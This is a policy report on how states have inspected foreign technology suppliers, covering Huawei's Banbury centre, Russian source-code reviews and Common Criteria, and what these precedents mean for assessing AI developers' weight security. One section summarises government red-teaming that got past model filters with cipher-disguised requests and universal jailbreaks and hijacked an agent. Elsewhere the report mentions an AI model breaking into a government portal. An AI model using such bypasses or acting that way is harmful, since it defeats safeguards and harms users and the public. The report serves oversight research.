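Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an arrangement with the British government. The staff worked for Huawei's British subsidiary, but they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort for about six months while officials vetted them, and in 2017 three failed and had to leave. Capacity Media's *Huawei claims ‘largest global cyber security centre’ in bid to reassure industry* describes the centre as funded by Huawei and, a little misleadingly, as staffed by experts from the British intelligence community.

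In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board in early 2014. The head of NCSC chairs it, a senior Huawei executive is deputy chair, and the other members have included officials and security chiefs from BT and Vodafone. Under its terms of reference, reproduced in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board works by consensus, but GCHQ decides if the members disagree. GCHQ also leads the appointment of the centre's senior managers. Huawei therefore had a say on the body that judged its products but could not block a decision.

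Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, recruitment or access to equipment. They found no major concerns, although in 2020 Huawei fulfilled six of nine hardware requests late. The auditors did not judge the quality of the technical work, which NCSC reviewed separately.

The building needed approval from both British officials, who judged it secure enough for sensitive work, and Huawei, which accepted it as a place to keep all its source code (the instructions that programmers write). An AI developer that let a government team read its code would probably want a similar right to approve where the team worked.

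### How the centre examined equipment

NCSC, the telecoms companies and the centre drew up a yearly programme, and NCSC gave the final approval. NCSC wanted every relevant product evaluated at least once every two years. Some evaluations covered a single product, such as a mobile phone base station. Others covered a whole deployment, and for these the centre's staff built copies of the operators' networks on site.

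The centre reported each flaw to NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) mentions an exception for flaws of national significance. Huawei might have to wait for the full details of those flaws while British networks were being secured, as it did in 2019. Huawei's equipment ran networks around the world, so GCHQ's spies could have found the same flaws useful. No public evidence shows that they used any, and telling Huawei by default made it harder to keep a flaw secret for long.

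The hardest task was to show that British networks ran the same code the reviewers had read. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, which the machine runs. The staff in Banbury read the source code, but the equipment on a British mast ran a binary that Huawei had built in China. If the binary did not match the source code, the equipment could contain a flaw or a hidden function that no reviewer had seen.

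The centre tried to solve this by building the binary itself from the source code and comparing the result with Huawei's official version. Differences were acceptable if the centre could explain them. This was difficult at first because Huawei had sent only part of the source code, and it redelivered the code for every product during 2017. Huawei also could not reliably produce the same binary twice, because some of its tools gave different results from the same source code and the computers it used for building still contained leftovers from earlier work.

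Huawei and the centre produced a repeatable build for one of four trial products, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could use that version. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) called the exercise impractical "at any useful scale" under Huawei's existing methods. A year later the centre had matched eight builds, each as a special project. Huawei promised to provide matching code for all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020.

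Even a perfect match would have shown only that the reviewers had read the right code, which could still be full of flaws.

NCSC learned a lot more when its technical staff visited Huawei's site in Shanghai in June 2018. Huawei presented its process for managing software components and some evidence that its engineers followed it. NCSC then picked one common component, an encryption library called OpenSSL, and had engineers search the live development database for it. They found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including some with known flaws. The staff in Banbury might never have discovered this from the documents Huawei chose to send.

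### What the board reported from 2018 to 2021

| Report | Year examined | Staff at year end | Evaluations completed | The board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | No total given; one post vacant | 27 products, 3 deployments | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 2018 | 38 | 39 products, 3 deployments | Limited assurance; no material progress on earlier problems |
| 2020 | 2019 | 39 | 42 products, 4 deployments | Limited assurance; limited progress |
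| 2021 | 2020 | 39 | 24 products, 5 deployments | No overall improvement in quality; progress on specific faults |

The board used "limited assurance" to mean that it could only partly vouch for Britain's ability to manage the risks from Huawei's equipment. It could give even this assurance mainly because the centre understood the defects well. The centre did fewer evaluations in 2020 because the pandemic restricted how many staff could be in the building, the only place they could do the most sensitive work.

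In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords. In one version of the software for a 4G base station, reviewers found 70 full copies of OpenSSL in four versions. A later version had only six copies but still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. Reviewers also found that programmers had given an unsafe function a safe-sounding name, so a check of the source code would have missed it. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

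NCSC did not think the Chinese state had caused these defects. Huawei (2019) claimed that the board's report showed its equipment had no "backdoors" (deliberately hidden ways in). But NCSC had commented only on the defects it had found, and the centre could not rule out backdoors because it could not yet match most source code to the installed software.

Huawei was much better at repairing individual faults than at changing the way it wrote software. British officials first asked it to keep proper track of its code and build tools in 2010. The centre described continuing problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected. In 2018 the centre found the same problems across the company's products. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board saw no detailed plan for the money.

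Repairs to an outdated operating system went better once they had started. Work on the networks began 18 months after NCSC discovered the problem, and by the end of 2019 Huawei and the operators had dealt with only 17% of the affected circuit boards. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that 25% still needed work a year later, partly because other circuit boards had reached the end of their supported life. That year the Oversight Board no longer used the phrase "limited assurance". It expected a new telecoms security law to address the deeper problems.

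NCSC saw the discovery of so many defects as a sign that the arrangement was working. That is a fair judgement of the inspectors, who found serious problems year after year. But the board could not make a company in Shenzhen reorganise its engineering, and the operators kept running flawed equipment in the meantime. An assessor who gave an AI developer an equally good list of weaknesses could have the same problem if the developer had no deadline for fixing them.

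### How American sanctions changed the British decision

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei stay in the country's 5G networks, with limits on how much of its equipment operators could use. NCSC (2020) published advice on high-risk suppliers the same day, and the continued work in Banbury was one of the safeguards. On 14 July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of the year and to remove all of it by the end of 2027.

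American law had changed in between. In May 2019 the United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American technology to listed companies. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls to certain goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020). 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* explains that this covered American technology in the tools that companies used to design and manufacture chips for Huawei. A factory in Taiwan that made those chips with American software or equipment could now need permission from Washington.

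NCSC concluded that the rule had increased the risk to British networks. Huawei would have to redesign products around chips from other sources, and the centre would know much less about the new versions. In late 2019, the centre had begun examining products from which Huawei had removed American parts, and found that it would need to put far more effort into hardware, which could limit how many products it could check. NCSC doubted that it could give sufficient assurance for some of the products the rule would force Huawei to change.

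NCSC also expected Huawei to run short of chips within three to twelve months. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense* quotes this estimate and Huawei's offer to set aside enough equipment and spares to supply two British operators for five years. The stockpile could have kept deliveries going for a while, but it would not have helped the centre assess the redesigned products that followed.

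NCSC's explanation covers only the technical reasons for the decision. American officials had warned that Britain's use of Huawei could affect intelligence sharing, and many Conservative MPs wanted Huawei out regardless of the chip rule. The oversight board had no part in the decision. The technical argument was still sound in itself. The Banbury staff were as skilled in July as they had been in January, but the American rule had changed what they would have to inspect.

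The United States was neither Huawei's home state nor the inspecting state, and it could affect the assessment of a European AI developer in a similar way. If it stopped Nvidia from supplying Mistral, for example, Mistral would have to move its models to other processors, and assessors would need to examine the new hardware and the software that runs on it.

The sanctions also made it harder for the inspectors to obtain tools for their tests, because their centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary and so was on the Entity List too. In November 2020 Huawei and NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. In October 2022 the government sent legally binding directions on the use of Huawei equipment to 35 telecoms providers, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003*. By then the public could no longer follow the inspectors'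 findings. The annual reports had stopped after 2021, although work in Banbury continued, according to City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*.

### Russian reviews of American software

Russia had a similar worry about American technology. It required companies to show its reviewers the source code of some products before government agencies and state-run companies could buy them. One reason was to check that American intelligence had not hidden spying tools in the software, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Schneier's *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians*. Russia does not belong to Common Criteria, an international arrangement for recognising product tests, so a certificate from elsewhere could not replace its own review.

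These reviews became more frequent as relations with the West worsened. Reuters reported in June 2017 that the responsible agency had carried out 28 reviews of Western products in three years, compared with 13 between 1996 and 2013. Cisco, IBM and SAP were among the companies that had agreed to let Russia examine some of their code.

The most controversial review was of ArcSight, a program that collects records from across a network and alerts analysts to possible attacks. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that ArcSight's American owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), had let a Russian defence agency examine the program. The US Army, Navy and Air Force relied on ArcSight. They ran it on the military's network for secret communications, according to The Register's *HPE coughed up source code for Pentagon's IT defenses to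 ... Russia* (2017).

The Russian company Echelon carried out the review in 2016 for the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, the agency that certifies security products. HPE needed the certificate to sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector. Six former American intelligence officials told Reuters that the review could help Moscow find weaknesses in the software, according to UNIAN's *HP Enterprise let Russia scrutinize cyberdefense system used by Pentagon*. An attacker who knew how to stop ArcSight from raising the alarm could move around a military network unnoticed. Schneier pointed out that every other ArcSight customer faced the same danger. But nobody Reuters interviewed knew of any hack that the review had made possible.

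HPE said in its defence that the reviewers worked at an HPE research centre outside Russia, where company staff supervised them and no code could leave the building. The company said it would never "take actions that compromise the security of our products", according to E-Commerce Times' *HPE Gave Russia Deep Dive Into Security Software Used by Pentagon*. If HPE's account is right, Schneier was mistaken to write that HPE gave the Russians a copy.

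A controlled room prevents the theft of a whole program, which is too long to memorise. It gives much less protection against a reviewer leaving with knowledge of a single flaw. A reviewer who noticed that ArcSight mishandled one kind of message could remember that and write it down at home. The company could see which files the reviewer had opened but could not tell what he had learned from them.

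HPE therefore also depended on the reviewers' honesty. Echelon's president told Reuters that his company had to report flaws to the Russian government, but only after telling the developer and getting its permission. It was almost impossible for outsiders to check whether Echelon followed this rule, as it would be with a promise from GCHQ to delete its notes on a developer's network.

Symantec, an American maker of security software, stopped cooperating with Russian source code reviews because it did not consider one of the testing laboratories independent enough of the government. In October 2017 its chief executive, Greg Clark, told Reuters that it no longer let any government review its source code. He thought the business it might win was not worth losing customers' confidence. ArcSight's new owner, the British company Micro Focus, also said that it would restrict reviews by high-risk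 governments.

Symantec could afford to refuse because it would lose only its sales to the Russian state. An AI developer might refuse a foreign security assessment for the same reason, and would often lose even less. It would also worry about leaks at least as much, since the assessors would be compiling a list of ways to reach its model's weights.

### Section 1655 and Microsoft's programme

The Pentagon had been relying on software that a Russian contractor had studied, and HPE had no general duty to tell it so. Congress responded with section 1655 of the defence act for 2019, which President Trump signed in August 2018. A supplier of information technology has to make certain disclosures before the Pentagon can use products it buys from that supplier:

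- If the supplier wrote code specially for the Pentagon, it must disclose whether any foreign government has reviewed that code.
- For other products the Pentagon uses, it must disclose reviews by countries that the Pentagon lists as cybersecurity risks.
- It must also disclose any obligation to let a foreign government review code as a condition of a sale.

The disclosures cover the five years before the act and the period since. The law does not forbid foreign reviews, but if a disclosure reveals a risk, the Pentagon has to reduce it, for example by putting conditions in the contract. The Pentagon did not propose detailed rules for suppliers until November 2024.

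Most British security assessments of an American AI developer would probably not trigger section 1655. Britain is unlikely to be on the Pentagon's list, and an assessment agreed with NCSC would not normally be a condition of a sale. The developer would have to be more careful if the assessors might read code it had written for the Pentagon. Congress could easily extend the disclosure duty to cover security assessments, so that Washington would learn of them without gaining a veto.

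By then, Microsoft had spent years trying to make government reviews routine. It launched its Government Security Program in 2003, and Russia and China were among the first countries to join. Officials from participating governments can read the source code of Windows and other products through a secure online service or at Microsoft's "transparency centers", where they use Microsoft's equipment and cannot take the code away. They can also ask Microsoft's engineers questions and receive information about threats.

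Because Microsoft sets the terms for every government, it doesn't have to negotiate a new arrangement each time it wants to sell a product. It can also tell any government that it has shown no other government more. But visitors still need a way to check that the code on the screen matches the copy of Windows in their own ministries, a problem the evaluators at Banbury worked on for years. A hostile government can also learn about flaws from the code it sees in a Microsoft reading room, just as it could in HPE's.

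### Access, findings and rewards

| Arrangement | What the inspectors could see | Who held the findings | What the company gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei in Banbury | Source code, equipment, copies of operators' networks and, on visits, some development systems in China | NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei | A place in the British market, with restrictions from 2020 |
| HPE and Russia | ArcSight's source code in a supervised room | Echelon and HPE; the Russian government too, if HPE agreed | Permission to sell to the Russian public sector |
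| Microsoft's programme | Source code on Microsoft's terms | The visiting government, and Microsoft if the visitors reported a flaw | Governments' confidence in its products |

Britain's inspectors saw far more than Russia's are known to have seen, and Huawei could be fairly sure of hearing about what they found. Huawei paid the inspectors, its executives sat on the oversight board, and it would have been awkward to stay silent for long about a serious flaw. The arrangement also caused Huawei a lot of public embarrassment. HPE had to show less and avoided publicity until Reuters found out, but it had only Echelon's assurance that the Russians were not keeping flaws to themselves.

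In Banbury the two governments did not have to trust each other. Britain vetted the staff, Huawei controlled the building, and outside accountants checked that neither the budget nor the deliveries were distorting the work. An AI developer and a host state could copy most of this arrangement.

### Why an AI developer is a different case

Britain and Russia could both press for inspections because the companies wanted to sell there. Britain could keep Huawei out of its networks, and Russia could refuse HPE a certificate. A government that wants to inspect how an AI developer protects its weights may have nothing comparable to withhold, particularly if its public services already depend on the developer's models. Mistral's case is closer to Huawei's, because the French armed forces are a customer and could make a security assessment a condition of their next contract.

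The harm from a flaw also falls on different people. British operators and their customers ran the risk when Huawei shipped a faulty base station. An AI developer that leaves a gap in its network may lose a model worth billions of dollars, so it should be quicker than Huawei to fix flaws. It might still spend too little on security, because a thief could use the stolen model to attack hospitals or banks that have no say in the developer's budget.

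The inspectors would also have to work differently. Huawei could copy one version of its software to Banbury, where staff could study it for months without disrupting phone service. But the defences around a developer's weights change whenever someone joins the company, moves a server or updates the login system. A team could read the code and network diagrams in a controlled room, as in HPE's case, but it would have to run break-in tests on the live network and test the guards on site.

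Capability testing is closer to what happened in Banbury and Russia, because AISI also examines a product that people will use. It has a version of the matching problem too, since the model AISI tests may have different safeguards from the one the public receives. In a security assessment, the equivalent danger is a mismatch between the developer's written policies and how its systems work. NCSC's search of the database in Shanghai is a good model for dealing with that, because its staff chose the component after Huawei had given its presentation, which left Huawei no time to tidy up.

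The freedom to choose what gets examined needs protection. In 2020 a contractual matter limited NCSC's freedom to decide which products the centre examined, and the HCSEC Oversight Board objected that nothing should constrain that decision, legally or practically. If an AI developer could steer assessors away from its weakest systems, neither the developer nor the government that sent the assessors would learn much from the assessment.

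## Ways for states to share or recognise an assessment

A developer with sites in three countries could face three break-in tests, and three governments would then hold lists of its weaknesses. Mutual recognition, in which one state accepts another's assessment without repeating it, would mean fewer tests and fewer governments holding such lists. States could also run a test together or rely on assessors they all trust. Governments already have similar arrangements for smart cards, AI models and defence companies, but none has publicly used one for the defences around model weights.

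### How one country's certificate counts in another

Common Criteria is an international standard for checking the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. About thirty countries accept certificates issued under it. The manufacturer writes down which attacks its product should resist and hires a licensed laboratory, usually a private company, to examine the product. A government body, such as Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate if it agrees with the results. That body sees the laboratory's full technical report, but other countries normally see only the certificate and a shorter public report.

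Certificates have seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which show how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At EAL2 the laboratory works from an outline of the design and looks for flaws that an attacker with basic skills could use. At EAL4 it also reads source code and checks how the manufacturer protects its development site.

BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains that, since 2014, states have generally recognised each other's certificates only up to EAL2. The main exception is for products that meet detailed requirements that governments and manufacturers wrote together for that type of product. Lowering the limit from EAL4 excluded the check on the manufacturer's premises, which is the part of an evaluation most like a security assessment of a developer.

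Recognition is harder at the higher levels because more depends on the individual tester. SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (2010), which agencies from eight European countries including Britain joined, acknowledges that written criteria cannot cover everything and that evaluators will often need "expert professional judgement". Two teams of skilled attackers may reach different verdicts on the same product, whereas laboratories that follow the same checklist should agree. A government that accepts the weaker team's verdict could buy a product with a flaw its own testers would have found.

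The European agencies went further among themselves by checking one another's work. They agreed to accept certificates up to EAL4 for all products, and higher ones for certain types if the issuing body could prove extra competence. A new certification body needed unanimous approval, and other members observed its work first. Members aimed to reassess each body at least every five years. They also wrote joint guidance on attack methods so that French and German laboratories would try the same attacks on a smart card.

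The EU has since built its own certification scheme on this agreement, according to the regulation's text on Lexaris. The scheme has five levels of vulnerability testing, and a copy of the rules on Glama shows that a product must reach one of the top three to earn the label "high". Under a further agreement, which ANSSI publishes, France and Germany recognise each other's fixed-time certificates. For these, a laboratory has a set number of days to look for flaws, which is closer to a break-in test than a long review of documents. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 but still accepts those from other countries.

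Even under the European agreement, a government may reject a certificate for a use that involves classified information, but only for that use. For example, France could accept a German certificate for a firewall in a town hall and refuse it for the same firewall at an army headquarters. The worldwide arrangement has a similar exception.

### Recognising a test against state attackers

Governments would find it much harder to recognise another state's test at RAND's SL4, because they could not judge whether the assessors had tried the right methods unless they knew those methods too. Britain and the United States already share much of this knowledge through the Five Eyes. Britain and France probably share less, and the European Commission, which has no intelligence agency, would have to take most of the verdict on trust.

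A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product, which a doubtful government can buy and examine for itself. A developer's network, however, changes all the time, so an assessment of it would need an expiry date, perhaps after a year. The developer should also have to report major changes, such as moving its model weights to a new data centre.

To be useful to an ally, the verdict would have to include more than the word "passed". It could record the date, the sites, the type of attacker and whether the testers reached the dummy weights, without describing their route. Many countries could probably agree to recognise such a verdict at SL2 or SL3, where few of the methods are secret. At SL4, recognition would probably have to begin with two or three states whose agencies already work together.

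Those states would still want a national-security exception, and the one in Common Criteria would be too narrow. Model weights are usually commercial property, not classified information, so a government that feared their theft could not rely on that exception. A wider exception would make the agreement easier to sign but would allow more repeat tests.

Under a clause of the European agreement, a laboratory or government may disclose a company's secrets only with that company's written consent, which would suit AI developers well. In Five Eyes sharing, the equivalent right to refuse disclosure belongs to the agency that supplied the information, not to the company.

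### Joint tests by AISI and CAISI

Britain and the United States have more experience of testing models together. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes three pieces of work that AISI and CAISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

- Both institutes tried to defeat successive versions of the filters that block dangerous requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past the filters by disguising requests in ciphers, and they found "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many different requests. Anthropic changed the design of the filters in response.
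- CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and found two new vulnerabilities. By combining ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, it could take control of a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.
- AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI supplied versions of the models that did not refuse requests and let AISI read the reasoning of the system that monitors them. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

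AISI said one purpose of this work was to help developers "strengthen the security of their systems", but those systems were models, filters and products. Neither institute tested the companies' own defences. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent came closest, because it required conventional hacking skills, but the flaws endangered customers' sessions and not, as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's weights.

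The tests are still a useful precedent, since both institutes gave the companies details of unrepaired flaws and the companies acted on them. They are less useful as a guide to sharing between governments. Whittaker reports what the institutes told the companies but not what they told each other. If CAISI had waited a day before telling AISI about the ChatGPT Agent flaws, OpenAI would already have fixed them. But weaknesses in a corporate network can take months or years to repair, so two governments would need to agree in advance when each could see the other's findings.

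In May 2026 Britain and Australia announced a memorandum on cooperation between AISI and the institute that Australia was setting up. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: sharing information about AI's abilities, its risks and testing methods, doing joint research, and supporting an international network of institutes. It does not mention inspecting developers' defences or exchanging companies' confidential records. When an OpenAI model broke into Australia's Medicare portal the following month, Australia could consult experienced British colleagues under the memorandum, but the agreement gave it no access to OpenAI's records.

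The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU. Its members compare ways of testing models, as in the multilingual exercise that included Mistral Large. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several members' institutes also use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Sharing software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test and find out why the results differ. That would be a good start towards recognising capability tests, but the network has announced no certificates and no programme for assessing developers' defences.

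### BAE Systems and its American subsidiary

The US Defense Department is much stricter with foreign owners. BAE Systems, Britain's largest defence company, owns an American subsidiary that does secret work for the department. A special security agreement with the department allows the subsidiary to do this work and limits its British parent's influence.

Under such an agreement, the subsidiary has its own board, which includes American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the parent. The department must approve these outside directors, who outnumber the parent's representatives and sit with cleared American managers on a committee that oversees security. The parent still receives the profits and has a say in business strategy, but its representatives may not see classified work. The subsidiary also needs government-approved plans for visits from the parent, emails and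 calls between the two companies, and any services they share.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects the subsidiary and meets its security committee every year. If the agency finds serious failings, it can invalidate the subsidiary's clearance, which would stop the subsidiary from winning new classified contracts. These inspections mainly check whether the subsidiary follows the rules, so they would not necessarily show whether a foreign intelligence service could get in.

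Britain has imposed some similar conditions. When Cobham, owned by an American investment firm, bought the British defence company Ultra Electronics in 2022, the government accepted binding promises to protect sensitive information and continue supplies. To demand such promises from Google DeepMind, ministers would need a new deal to review or a valuable contract to withhold.

The two companies' shared systems would be a bigger obstacle. BAE's American subsidiary can keep classified designs on a separate network because its British parent can run the rest of its business without them. Google DeepMind's researchers in London depend on Google's login system, code and American data centres, and they help to build models that Google owns and sells. A board of British citizens could hardly stop Google from seeing its own models' weights. To separate the London operation, Google would have to give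 it a separate network and probably its own training computers, and a thief could still steal the weights from an American data centre.

Withholding the findings from the parent could also make the company less secure, because Google's American staff would probably have to fix any flaw in the shared login system.

Britain could apply the American rules to a smaller part of the business. If Google supplied a copy of Gemini for secret government work, the contract could require separate servers in Britain, cleared British managers and regular inspections by the NCSC. Those inspections would show how well Google protected that copy, but would reveal very little about how it protected the others.

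### Private assessors whom two states have cleared

Two governments could agree on who examines the company without changing its structure. A private firm would employ the assessors, and both states would have to approve them. The Huawei centre used a similar arrangement with one state, in which a Huawei company employed the staff and Britain vetted them. No AI developer has publicly announced a version with two states.

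Having both Britain and the United States clear every assessor would be difficult, because the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. In rare cases, it gives foreigners a limited authorisation, up to Secret. It would be more practical for each government to clear its own citizens on a joint team and confirm their clearances to the other.

The team could keep its detailed findings on the developer's computers and send both governments the same short verdict. Neither government would then have a list of weaknesses to lose or misuse. Either could still stop the work by withdrawing an assessor's clearance, and British law would protect an assessor who passed the findings to GCHQ even if the developer objected. The assessors' firm might also soften its verdict if it wanted more business from the developer.

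An official check on the firm would help with that last problem. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for companies that evaluate AI models in critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation service certify the companies that meet them. Their proposal is about testing models, but the service could certify firms that test networks in the same way.

Foreign governments might still want a state to take responsibility for the verdict. The European agreement lets private laboratories do the testing but doesn't let purely commercial bodies issue certificates, because recognition requires "mutual trust and understanding between governmental organisations". For a British and American team, NCSC and a US agency could jointly sign the verdict after checking a sample of the evidence on the developer's premises.

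### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Developers have meanwhile started to bring in private evaluators they choose themselves. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic named its first partner within a week. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which evaluators argued against significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

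The right to publish was harder to settle. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

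On 15 October Anthropic gave six people from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions. METR can say publicly that it thinks the redactions are excessive, without revealing what Anthropic removed, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Other evaluators have weaker terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish.

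OpenAI announced a more restricted programme on 16 November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports an outside researcher's complaint that none of the groups could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that this kind of work had no standards yet and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

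In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since ordinary employees do not need permission to talk to colleagues.

None of these announcements includes a test of how well the company protects its weights. OpenAI's assessors are studying whether models behave as their developers intend and whether the company would notice if they didn't. METR's team at Anthropic has a broader remit, including the company's safety practices, so it could probably ask about security. But METR, like AISI, specialises in testing models, not corporate networks. The accounts of METR's staff also give spies a few more targets.

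Some of the terms would matter just as much in a security assessment. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a security assessor accepted that rule and an engineer revealed that colleagues shared a password, the company could keep this out of the verdict by declining to confirm it, unless the assessor found other evidence. METR's right to object publicly to redactions is more useful, because a government that saw only the verdict would know that something was missing.

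Evaluators who depend on an invitation may also be cautious about what they write. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident over six days, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits. They told Reuters that they stood by their findings, but that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redactions. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners and admits that the comparison is imperfect, but a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

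### Findings, verdicts and vetoes

The table shows who learns what under each arrangement. The entries for private assessors describe the version proposed above.

| Arrangement | Sees the raw findings | Sees only a verdict or summary | Can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The manufacturer, the laboratory and the certifying state | Other member states and the public | The manufacturer, by not applying; any member, for its own classified uses |
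| AISI and CAISI tests in 2025 | The developer and the institute that ran the test; possibly the other institute | Other governments and the public | The developer; each government, for its own institute |
| UK–Australia memorandum and the international network | Whoever ran the test; others only if the developer agrees (inferred) | Other members | The developer, if its model is closed; any member, by not taking part |
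| BAE's American subsidiary | The US government and the subsidiary's cleared managers | The British parent, at most | The parent, by refusing the agreement; the US government, by withholding clearance |
| Private assessors with two states' approval | The assessors and the developer | Both governments | The developer; either government |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's team and Anthropic | Governments and the public, through published reports | Anthropic, by ending METR's access, but not by vetoing a report |
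| OpenAI's pilot programme | OpenAI and, within agreed limits, each assessor | Governments and the public, through published reports | OpenAI, by withholding information or ending access |

A government that receives only a verdict could ask to send an observer, as Europe's certification bodies do. If the developer and the assessing state agreed, the observer would watch part of the break-in test at the developer's premises and leave without notes or copies. The government could then judge how good the assessors were without running another test.
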